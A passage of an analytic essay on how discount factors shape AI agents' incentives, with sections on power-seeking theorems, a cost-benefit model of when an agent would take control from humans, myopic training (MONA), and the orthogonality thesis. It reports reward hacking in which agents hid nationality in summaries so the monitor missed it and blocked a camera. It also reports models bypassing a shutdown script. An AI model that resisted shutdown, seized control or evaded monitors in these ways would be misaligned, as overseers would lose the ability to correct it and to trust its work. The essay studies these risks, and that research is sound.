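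A patient agent also has more reason to keep its options open. Suppose one of two projects will yield a reward of 10 in twenty steps, and the agent can't yet tell which. It can pick one at random, or give up a reward of 1 now to keep both going. Keeping both raises the reward it expects in twenty steps from 5 to 10, but only an agent with γ above about 0.92 would make that trade. The agent doesn't value money, survival or choice for its own sake in any of these cases.

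A simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows that an agent's behaviour can change sharply with the discount factor γ. The agent could collect a reward of 4 at every step or follow a policy that brought more reward later. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small rewards, which total 792 over a run. With γ at 0.6 or above, it followed the slower policy and collected 33,000. At 0.5, it wavered between the two.

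### Power across many goals

The agents in these examples have goals that more time and money would serve. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether the same is true of most goals. They fix an environment with finitely many states and vary the reward function. A state's power is then the value the agent could get from it by acting optimally, averaged over a range of reward functions:

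Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in the state, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

They use "most" in an unusual sense. They take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as oppose it. So "most" may mean only half, and every shuffled version counts equally.

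"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that, at every discount factor γ, states that offer more options tend to have more power, and actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. But both results require the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, including its timing, and few environments meet this condition. The more widely applicable results, including the main one about shutdown, are for γ = 1, where the agent maximises its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends not to end up stuck in any particular state, so it tends to avoid shutdown, a state it can never leave.

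A small example shows why γ matters. An agent at a fork can enter a shutdown state, or spend one step in a corridor and then settle in any of three rooms. We assign rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these five states in each of the 120 possible orders, and the agent receives a state's reward at every step it spends there.

| γ | Orders in which the agent avoids shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 55% |
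| 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 75% |
| 1 | 75% |

The impatient agent cares mainly about the corridor's reward, which is equally likely to be higher or lower than the shutdown state's. The patient agent compares shutdown with the best of three rooms. The theorems that hold for every γ don't cover this case, because the agent reaches the shutdown state one step sooner than it could reach any room. They would apply if the agent could also stay in the corridor.

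Turner and colleagues prove that an action which gains strictly more power than another at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether actions that tend to be optimal at γ = 1 also tend to be optimal when γ is close to 1. They conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information from the agent.

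In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument beyond optimal agents to any decision-maker whose choice we can redirect by changing a parameter, such as its goal. The argument does not cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever the parameter is.

### Goals that fit the training data

Developers don't choose an agent's goal at random, so we may learn little about trained agents by counting all possible goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore counts only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. It assumes that the agent learns one of these at random and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on.

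In this model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. Suppose it can visit one of these states often enough that its discounted visits add up to more than one. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of that state and the shutdown state gives a goal that favours carrying on. Both goals fit the training data equally well. If n states can be visited this often, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

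Krakovna and Kramar assume a high γ, but how high it must be depends on how far away the states are. If the agent can reach a state in one step and stay there, any γ above 0 is enough. If getting there takes ten steps, γ has to exceed about 0.82, and if it takes a hundred, about 0.97. Suppose 1 state is one step away, 9 are ten steps away and 90 are a hundred steps away. Then the share of goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is at least 50 per cent at γ = 0.5, 91 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 99 per cent at γ = 0.99.

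The proof also assumes that the agent has learned a goal, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that no reward is negative. It further assumes that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

### When would a takeover pay?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses a simpler model with a single goal. An agent earns 1 a step while it runs, and at each step humans shut it down with probability p. It can instead spend one step, and pay a cost of C, to take control and remove the threat permanently. The two policies are worth

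- cooperating: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- taking over: γ/(1 − γ) − C

If C is 0, taking over is better when γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p). This threshold is about 0.91 if the chance of shutdown at each step is 1 per cent, and about 0.99 if the chance is 0.01 per cent. So when humans are less likely to intervene, the agent has to be more patient for taking over to be the better option.

With p at 1 per cent, the most that the agent would pay to take over rises steeply with γ.

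| γ | Value of cooperating | Value of taking over at no cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9 | None |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
| 0.999 | 91.0 | 999 | 908 |

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, that p never changes and that the agent gives up reward for the attempt only once. Dropping the first assumption can reverse the agent's decision. If an attempt had an even chance of failing, and failure meant shutdown, the agent with γ = 0.99 wouldn't try even if it had to give up no reward, because it would expect 49.5 from trying and 50.3 from not trying. The agent with γ = 0.999 would still try, since it would expect about 500 from trying and 91 from not trying.

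Saklakov also says that almost every reward function favours avoiding shutdown, which goes beyond what Turner and colleagues proved. In the corridor example, a quarter of the orders favour shutdown even when the agent is perfectly patient.

### Thorstad's criticism

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that avoiding a terminal state is very different from disempowering humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent that improves its ability to achieve its goals may be trying to save whales.

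He also objects to counting reward functions to predict what an agent will do. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If we trust this result, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reject it because a clever agent would see that counting sheep is much the same as being switched off, we have no reason to trust the original count, which implied that the agent would avoid shutdown.

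*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to respect people's requests may well respect an unfamiliar request to shut down.

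Thorstad is right about the counting, but the best reply doesn't rely on it. Under Saklakov's takeover formula, an agent that earns a steady reward only while it runs, and can prevent its own shutdown with little effort or risk, has a reason to do so that grows with its patience. The formula doesn't show whether most goals give an agent such a reason. Dreamland doesn't weaken this agent's reason, because the agent would earn nothing there.

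The bank robbery example is still relevant, since concern for people would make a takeover less attractive to the agent. But if the agent is patient, the gain from a takeover can outweigh some kinds of concern. Suppose that harming people makes the agent lose 500, once, when it takes over. This would deter it at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.999. Now suppose that it loses more than 1 at every later step while people remain disempowered. The loss then grows with patience as fast as the gain does, so a takeover is not worthwhile at any γ.

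So the reply supports the conclusion that very patient agents would have a strong reason to take control if they could, provided they have no lasting concern for people. Thorstad doubts that developers will produce agents with so little concern, and none of these theorems bears on whether they will.

### Making an agent short-sighted

If patience strengthens an agent's reasons to resist shutdown, a developer might train the agent to be impatient. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way to do this at Google DeepMind. They trained an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. To keep the agent useful on longer tasks, they added to this reward an overseer's judgement of how much the step would help later. The foresight then comes from the overseer, so the agent has no incentive to learn long plans that the overseer wouldn't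 understand.

The MONA experiments were about reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and the code's reward depended on those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

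In the second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. The MONA agent scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its performance.

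The third experiment used a grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in, while the one-step agent did the task as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's judgements less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to succeed, but agents with some planning horizons still performed well without hacking.

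The main drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it can't easily learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could still mostly detect and correct. The language-model experiments also had only two steps each, so they don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on a task with hundreds of steps.

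The overseer must also judge a step without seeing its results. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision and the researchers based the approval on how well it did, and the agent went back to encoding nationality.

A strict one-step horizon has an advantage over steep discounting because it gives later rewards no weight at all. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about 0.1 per cent of its weight, so a reward of 2,000 is still worth nearly 2. A one-step agent also has no reason to bind its later selves, unlike the agents with longer moving horizons that Lattimore and Hutter studied.

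Another design leaves the agent patient but makes it indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grids to collect as many coins as they could in an episode of any given length, without preferring one length to another. If such an agent can extend its episode from two steps to five, it does so about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad objects that this can waste any amount of reward. That is a drawback, but an agent that always extended its run to earn more would have a reason to resist being switched off.

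### Why steep discounting gives no guarantee

In Saklakov's model, an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 never takes over, even if it faces a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at every step. This is partly because taking over brings no immediate reward. If it brought an immediate reward of more than a third of one step's normal reward, the agent would take over.

Impatient agents can also seek short-term power. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, shows that which action gains the most power depends on the discount factor γ. When γ is close to 0 and actions have predictable results, the action that gains the most power is the one that leads to the most choices at the next step. He suggests that impatient agents may tend to gather short-term power, and patient agents long-term power.

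A single step, such as transferring money or releasing a program, can do a lot of harm. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. Even in their coding task, the agent could have cheated in one step by writing a program that simply printed the expected answers.

Some language models have avoided shutdown when the benefit was almost immediate. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading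 models by explaining exactly how to comply. The models may simply have been trying to finish the task, but the chance to complete a few more maths problems would also give a very impatient agent enough reason to avoid shutdown.

A low γ in training also doesn't ensure that the trained agent is impatient, because the goal it learns may differ from the training objective. Krakovna and Kramar mention agents trained on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

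The same could happen with time. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models write coherent paragraphs although they learn to predict one word at a time. They also warn that if developers give a model a settled character, it may pursue long plans that its myopic training never rewarded. To find out how patient a trained agent is, a developer would have to test it, for example by offering it the machine that costs 50 and earns 1 a step.

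## Do the facts about discounting limit what a capable AI could want?

Developers can test how patient a trained agent is. Some philosophers think we could also predict part of the result, because a sufficiently intelligent mind would see that timing alone doesn't matter. If they are right, very capable AI systems would give up steep discounting, and perhaps other pointless goals, without anyone training them to.

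### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave reasons in 2012 not to assume that facts about discounting limit what a capable AI could want. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He imagines an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that only wants to calculate digits of π forever. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with simple goals like these than one with human values.

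The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then writing as if they had shown that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more carefully, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal.

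*Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a simple argument for the thesis. If an alien offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. Similarly, a good secretary could run the diary of Parfit's hedonist and move his painful appointments to Tuesdays. This shows that the same skill can serve very different goals, but it doesn't quite show that a mind with the skill could have any of those goals as its own, since the secretary may think her employer's preferences are irrational.

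Bostrom discusses Future-Tuesday Indifference because a critic might argue that if Parfit's hedonist is irrational, no highly intelligent agent could be like him. Bostrom answers that he "need take no stand" on whether Parfit is right to call the hedonist irrational, as long as we grant that the hedonist is "not necessarily unintelligent". The hedonist could have excellent instrumental rationality, even if he lacks some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational agent would have. Bostrom is mainly interested in what AI systems would do, and a system can fail a philosopher's standard of rationality and still be very powerful.

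Bostrom quotes Parfit's original version of the hedonist, whom a trader can exploit. The hedonist with fixed weights would have been a better example, because nobody can fault his planning.

### From "irrational" to "would be abandoned"

The opposing argument starts from the same case.

1. Indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.
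2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise this.
3. A mind that recognised it would stop being indifferent.
4. By the same reasoning, the mind would give up other pointless ends, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

Parfit argued only for the first claim, that the preference is irrational. To conclude that a capable planner would abandon it, we also need the claims about recognition and motivation, and neither follows from the first. Parfit's description of the hedonist makes them harder to defend, because the man has no false beliefs, so more ordinary knowledge wouldn't help him.

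This leads to the objection that the argument is circular, because it assumes that intelligence includes whatever the hedonist lacks, which Bostrom's thesis denies. We could define "intelligence" to include it, but a planner that lacked it would still be just as effective as before.

A defender can reply that her claim is a prediction, not a definition. We would expect a superintelligence to understand calculus and to know that there are no married bachelors, and it wouldn't learn either by observation alone. If it could discover such truths, it would be odd if it couldn't discover truths about reasons. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog compares building a superintelligence to evolution, which selected people for reproducing and not for being right about philosophy. Evolution still gave us a general ability to reason that we can use in philosophy, and building a superintelligence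 might do the same.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog believes that AI could become very good at philosophy, but isn't certain that it will. Reasoning may only make a mind's views more coherent, in which case a mind that starts with the wrong intuitions could stay wrong however well it reasons. The hedonist with fixed weights seems to be in this position. His preferences don't conflict, so he doesn't need to change them to be consistent. He would be incoherent only by a richer standard, like Chappell's demand that we treat like cases alike, and he may not care about that either.

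Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that intelligence, in one common sense of the word, includes insight into goals. People who worry about a superintelligence escaping human control imagine something like us but cleverer, with a general intelligence that includes the ability to reflect on its goals. In their view, the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a goal without examining it. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and then stop, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a general superintelligence couldn't do the same.

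In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung accepts that a superintelligence could probably change its goals, but thinks it might have no motive to, because agents usually serve their present goals best by keeping them. Dung points out that a player who wants her football team to win has a reason to keep that goal, since without it she might join the other side. An AI that wanted only paperclips might write better ethics papers than anyone else and still not care about the conclusions.

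People do revise their final goals, so Dung has to explain why an AI would not. He suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Or AI systems, unlike people, may get their goals from a process separate from their reasoning.

A simpler explanation may be that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another, as Müller and Cannon mention. The person counting sand presumably also wants company and rest, which gives him some reason to question the counting. The hedonist with fixed weights has one formula that settles every trade-off, so he has no such conflict to think about. A language model that has learned from the writing of millions of people may be more like the person counting sand.

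Another defence of the claim about motivation comes from metaethics. Dung attributes to Häggström an argument with three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If all three premises are true, it seems that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. One could make the same argument about prudence, since a superintelligence would also know that pain on a Tuesday is as bad as pain on any other day.

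Dung replies that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a sincere judgement. Suppose an AI says that pain on a Tuesday matters as much as pain on any other day, but then books its user's operation for a Tuesday to avoid milder pain on Wednesday. An internalist will say that the AI never sincerely made the judgement, but the user still suffers the worse pain. Bostrom adds that even if such judgements do motivate, other desires could be stronger. A highly intelligent system might also never form those judgements, or it might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as a belief or desire.

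So the claim that an agent would abandon an irrational preference is a substantial prediction about minds, and Parfit's example doesn't support it. People who share his intuition about Tuesdays can disagree about what a superintelligence would do.

### An argument from arbitrary discount factors

In reinforcement learning, γ is a number that engineers give to a planning algorithm. This suggests a separate argument that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals.

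1. The same planning algorithm can work with many values of γ.
2. Whatever γ is, a better planner gets a higher return as measured with that γ.
3. So an agent's skill at planning doesn't determine its γ.
4. Two agents with the same rewards but different values of γ can prefer different outcomes.
5. So skill at planning doesn't determine everything an agent wants.

In a simulation from *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, the same planner was short-sighted at low values of the discount factor γ and patient at high ones. The planner knew exactly how its environment worked, and chose each action by simulating up to ten steps ahead, using 10,000 samples. It could take a reward of 4 immediately, or go without reward for five steps and receive 1,000 on the sixth. At every γ setting from 0.1 to 1, it did what it had planned one step earlier.

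The planner switched back and forth between policies at γ = 0.5, probably because its search wasn't accurate enough to identify the better one. A more accurate search should fix this without changing γ.

Planning skill didn't guarantee consistency either. With one hyperbolic curve, the same planner decided at every step to take the small reward now and start working towards the large one on the next. It broke its plan 200 times and never collected the 1,000. This agent has a reason to change, because it keeps missing a reward it plans to get. The agent with γ = 0.4 collected no more reward, but it got what it preferred.

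Better planning needn't make an agent look more patient. Suppose a weak planner can find only two options, a reward of 10 now or 20 in five steps. A strong planner also finds ways to get 14 in one step or 40 in twenty. The table shows what each would choose, with the discounted value in brackets.

| γ | Weak planner's choice | Strong planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 now (10) | 14 at the next step (11.2) |
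| 0.9 | 20 in five steps (11.8) | 14 at the next step (12.6) |
| 0.99 | 20 in five steps (19.0) | 40 in twenty steps (32.7) |

At every γ, the strong planner does better by its own standards. At γ = 0.9, its extra skill leads it to take a smaller reward sooner.

Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, a critic has to show that an agent needs particular goals to have or learn certain abilities. Very low values of γ come close to being an example. At γ = 0.5, a reward twenty steps away has about a millionth of its full weight, so training would give an agent almost no incentive to learn to plan that far ahead. An agent that learned everything this way would probably be bad at long projects.

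But this rules out only extreme impatience, and it doesn't favour γ = 1 over 0.999. It also doesn't apply to an agent that acquires its ability to plan in another way. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested could apply almost any interest rate the prompt specified, so their ability to compare payments over time evidently didn't depend on having a particular rate of their own.

People sometimes support the orthogonality thesis by pointing out how many possible minds there are. A commenter in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* compares this to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. A theorem rules that out, and another theorem might show that enough cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. The comparison is fair, and it is a good reason to look at particular features of goals, such as time preference. Theorists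 have proved that certain axioms restrict the form of discounting, but these axioms leave the rate almost entirely free.

### Is γ part of what the agent wants?

An engineer may choose γ for purely technical reasons while caring only about the undiscounted total. Different values of γ would then be different means to the same end, like the different search depths of two chess programs that have the same goal of winning. If so, variation in γ is no evidence about how much agents' ends vary.

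We can find out which role γ has by asking what the agent would do with unlimited computing power. A chess program that searched deeper would play better by the standard it already had. But at γ = 0.8, the robot with the printer and mail loops could work out every consequence of both loops perfectly and would still choose the printer forever. In the robot's choices, γ works just as an end would, even if the engineer thinks of γ as a convenience.

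Pitis's results suggest a more precise version of the objection. For any γ below 1, we can find rewards that make the same policy optimal, so γ by itself isn't a goal. The argument doesn't depend on γ being a goal, because it compares agents with the same rewards but different values of γ. As we have seen, such agents can choose differently, so what an agent wants depends on both its rewards and γ.

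The objection does succeed against some uses of γ. For example, developers of language models may discount only when estimating how much each token helped, and leave the final reward undiscounted. This γ affects how well the model learns, and we shouldn't count it among the model's ends.

### Does a trained system inherit its γ?

The planner in the simulation calculated a discounted return every time it acted, but a trained neural network may not calculate one at all. Although the γ used in training helped shape the network, the network doesn't necessarily discount at that rate.

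Dung thinks that a system's reward function seems to determine its final goal, at least if having a goal only means behaving in a certain pattern. He points to game-playing agents that found ways to score without playing as intended, for instance by circling indefinitely. He takes this as evidence that a system can be very skilled at pursuing a meaningless goal. But the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had learned something other than what their training rewarded. Developers usually train language models without discounting (γ = 1), yet these models often prefer a smaller payment now to a larger one later when they choose for a user. The models may just be allowing for interest, but we can't infer their time preferences from their training settings.

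In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow mentions two related doubts about Bostrom's reasoning. First, an intelligent system might have no desires at all, since most technology performs its tasks without wanting anything. Second, a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible goals. If the second point is right, trained systems' time preferences might cluster around whatever suited their training. For example, an agent trained only on hour-long tasks might care little about what happened next week.

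Gallow's doubts are reasonable, and they mean that the argument from γ applies only to systems that actually maximise a discounted return when they plan. They don't support the view that capable minds would become temporally neutral. If a system can learn a time preference that its training objective didn't contain, time preferences can vary in one more way.

### Would a reflective mind be different?

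Müller and Cannon's distinction between two kinds of intelligence also leads to the most serious objection. A chess program can't wonder whether winning is worthwhile, because it has no information about anything except chess. The more general planners described in theory can't question their goals either. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* uses AIXI, an idealised agent too demanding to build, as an example of a superintelligence that could have essentially arbitrary goals. Müller and Cannon reply that AIXI and similar systems have no means of revising their reward functions. A planner that has no way to question its γ will, unsurprisingly, keep it.

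Dung concedes part of this. We can train an agent to be excellent at maximising almost any score in a video game, provided the rewards aren't too rare. He leaves open whether we could use an equally wide range of rewards to train an agent that can solve many kinds of complex real-world problems. If we couldn't, great ability would somewhat limit an agent's goals.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic". It argues that intelligence comes with values built in, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish. This may well be true of evolved minds, but human evolution produced near bias along with intelligence, so such a link wouldn't necessarily lead to temporal neutrality.

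*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* similarly argues that selection among competing AI systems favours goals that lead an agent to become more intelligent and keep its options open. Such selection would probably favour patience, as Ramsey's result does, but the argument concerns which agents survive, not what an agent would come to want by thinking.

Suppose, then, that an AI can reflect on its own γ of 0.9. It needs some standard for judging that value. If it asks which γ would bring about the future it now prefers, the answer will usually be 0.9. If it asks whether there is any good reason to care less about later rewards, it may well find none. But a Humean AI could accept that and keep discounting, because it doesn't think basic preferences need reasons. To give up its γ, the AI would have to care about not being arbitrary.

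A defender of convergence will say that any agent that understands what a reason is will have this concern. This is the same claim about motivation that appeared in the argument about Tuesdays. Experiments with γ can't settle it, because the planners in them don't understand reasons.

The argument from γ therefore supports only the conclusion that an AI could plan extremely well and still discount at almost any rate if it can't reflect on its ends or isn't moved by what it finds. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) accepts something similar, though it takes seriously the Kantian view that the desires of rational beings would converge. It says that convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, and that a "myopic machine" could be superintelligent in practice without being such an agent.

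### What each view predicts

These views differ on which constraints rational ends must meet and whether intelligence would lead an agent to meet them. In the table, "neutrality" means having no pure time preference.

| View | Consistency over time | Neutrality | Responsiveness to reasons | Prediction about a very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humean | Usually accepts | Rejects | Rejects for basic ends | It may remove costly reversals, but could keep any consistent time preference |
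| Realist who separates rationality from intelligence | Accepts | Usually accepts | Accepts | The same, though some of these preferences would be irrational |
| Müller and Cannon | Take no position | Take no position | Treat reflection on goals as part of general intelligence | It could revise its ends, but they don't say in which direction |
| Believer in convergence | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, and thinks intelligence brings it | It would become temporally neutral and give up pointless ends |

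The Humean and the realist who separates rationality from intelligence disagree about whether the hedonist is irrational, but they make the same prediction about what a capable AI could want, so Bostrom can avoid taking sides. The dispute that matters for predicting AI is between these two and the believer in convergence.

In principle, we could test the convergence view by training agents of increasing ability on the same objective, with the same discount factor, and checking whether their choices became more neutral. The test would be hard to do well, since an agent may look more patient just because its forecasts have improved, as Gabaix and Laibson's model shows. Language models are also trained on what people have written about time. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to pick up many human intuitions from their training data, and notes that current models already describe pointless,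 intense pain as bad. If a model called Future-Tuesday Indifference absurd, it might have reached that conclusion by reasoning or reproduced it from Parfit's writing.

The convergence view would not necessarily be good news if it were true. An AI that reasoned its way to temporal neutrality would be extremely patient, and patient agents can have stronger reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown. Whether the AI was dangerous would depend on what else it came to care about. According to a work published by Oxford University Press, superintelligences might converge on some higher purpose to which people are irrelevant, even if their designers had made them friendly.

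Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, is more hopeful. He would like people to eventually hand most important decisions to AI systems that change their values in response to good arguments. But he accepts that misaligned systems could have alien values, and he wants strong evidence of alignment and philosophical ability before people hand over any such power. He would not accept an AI's intelligence alone as enough evidence.
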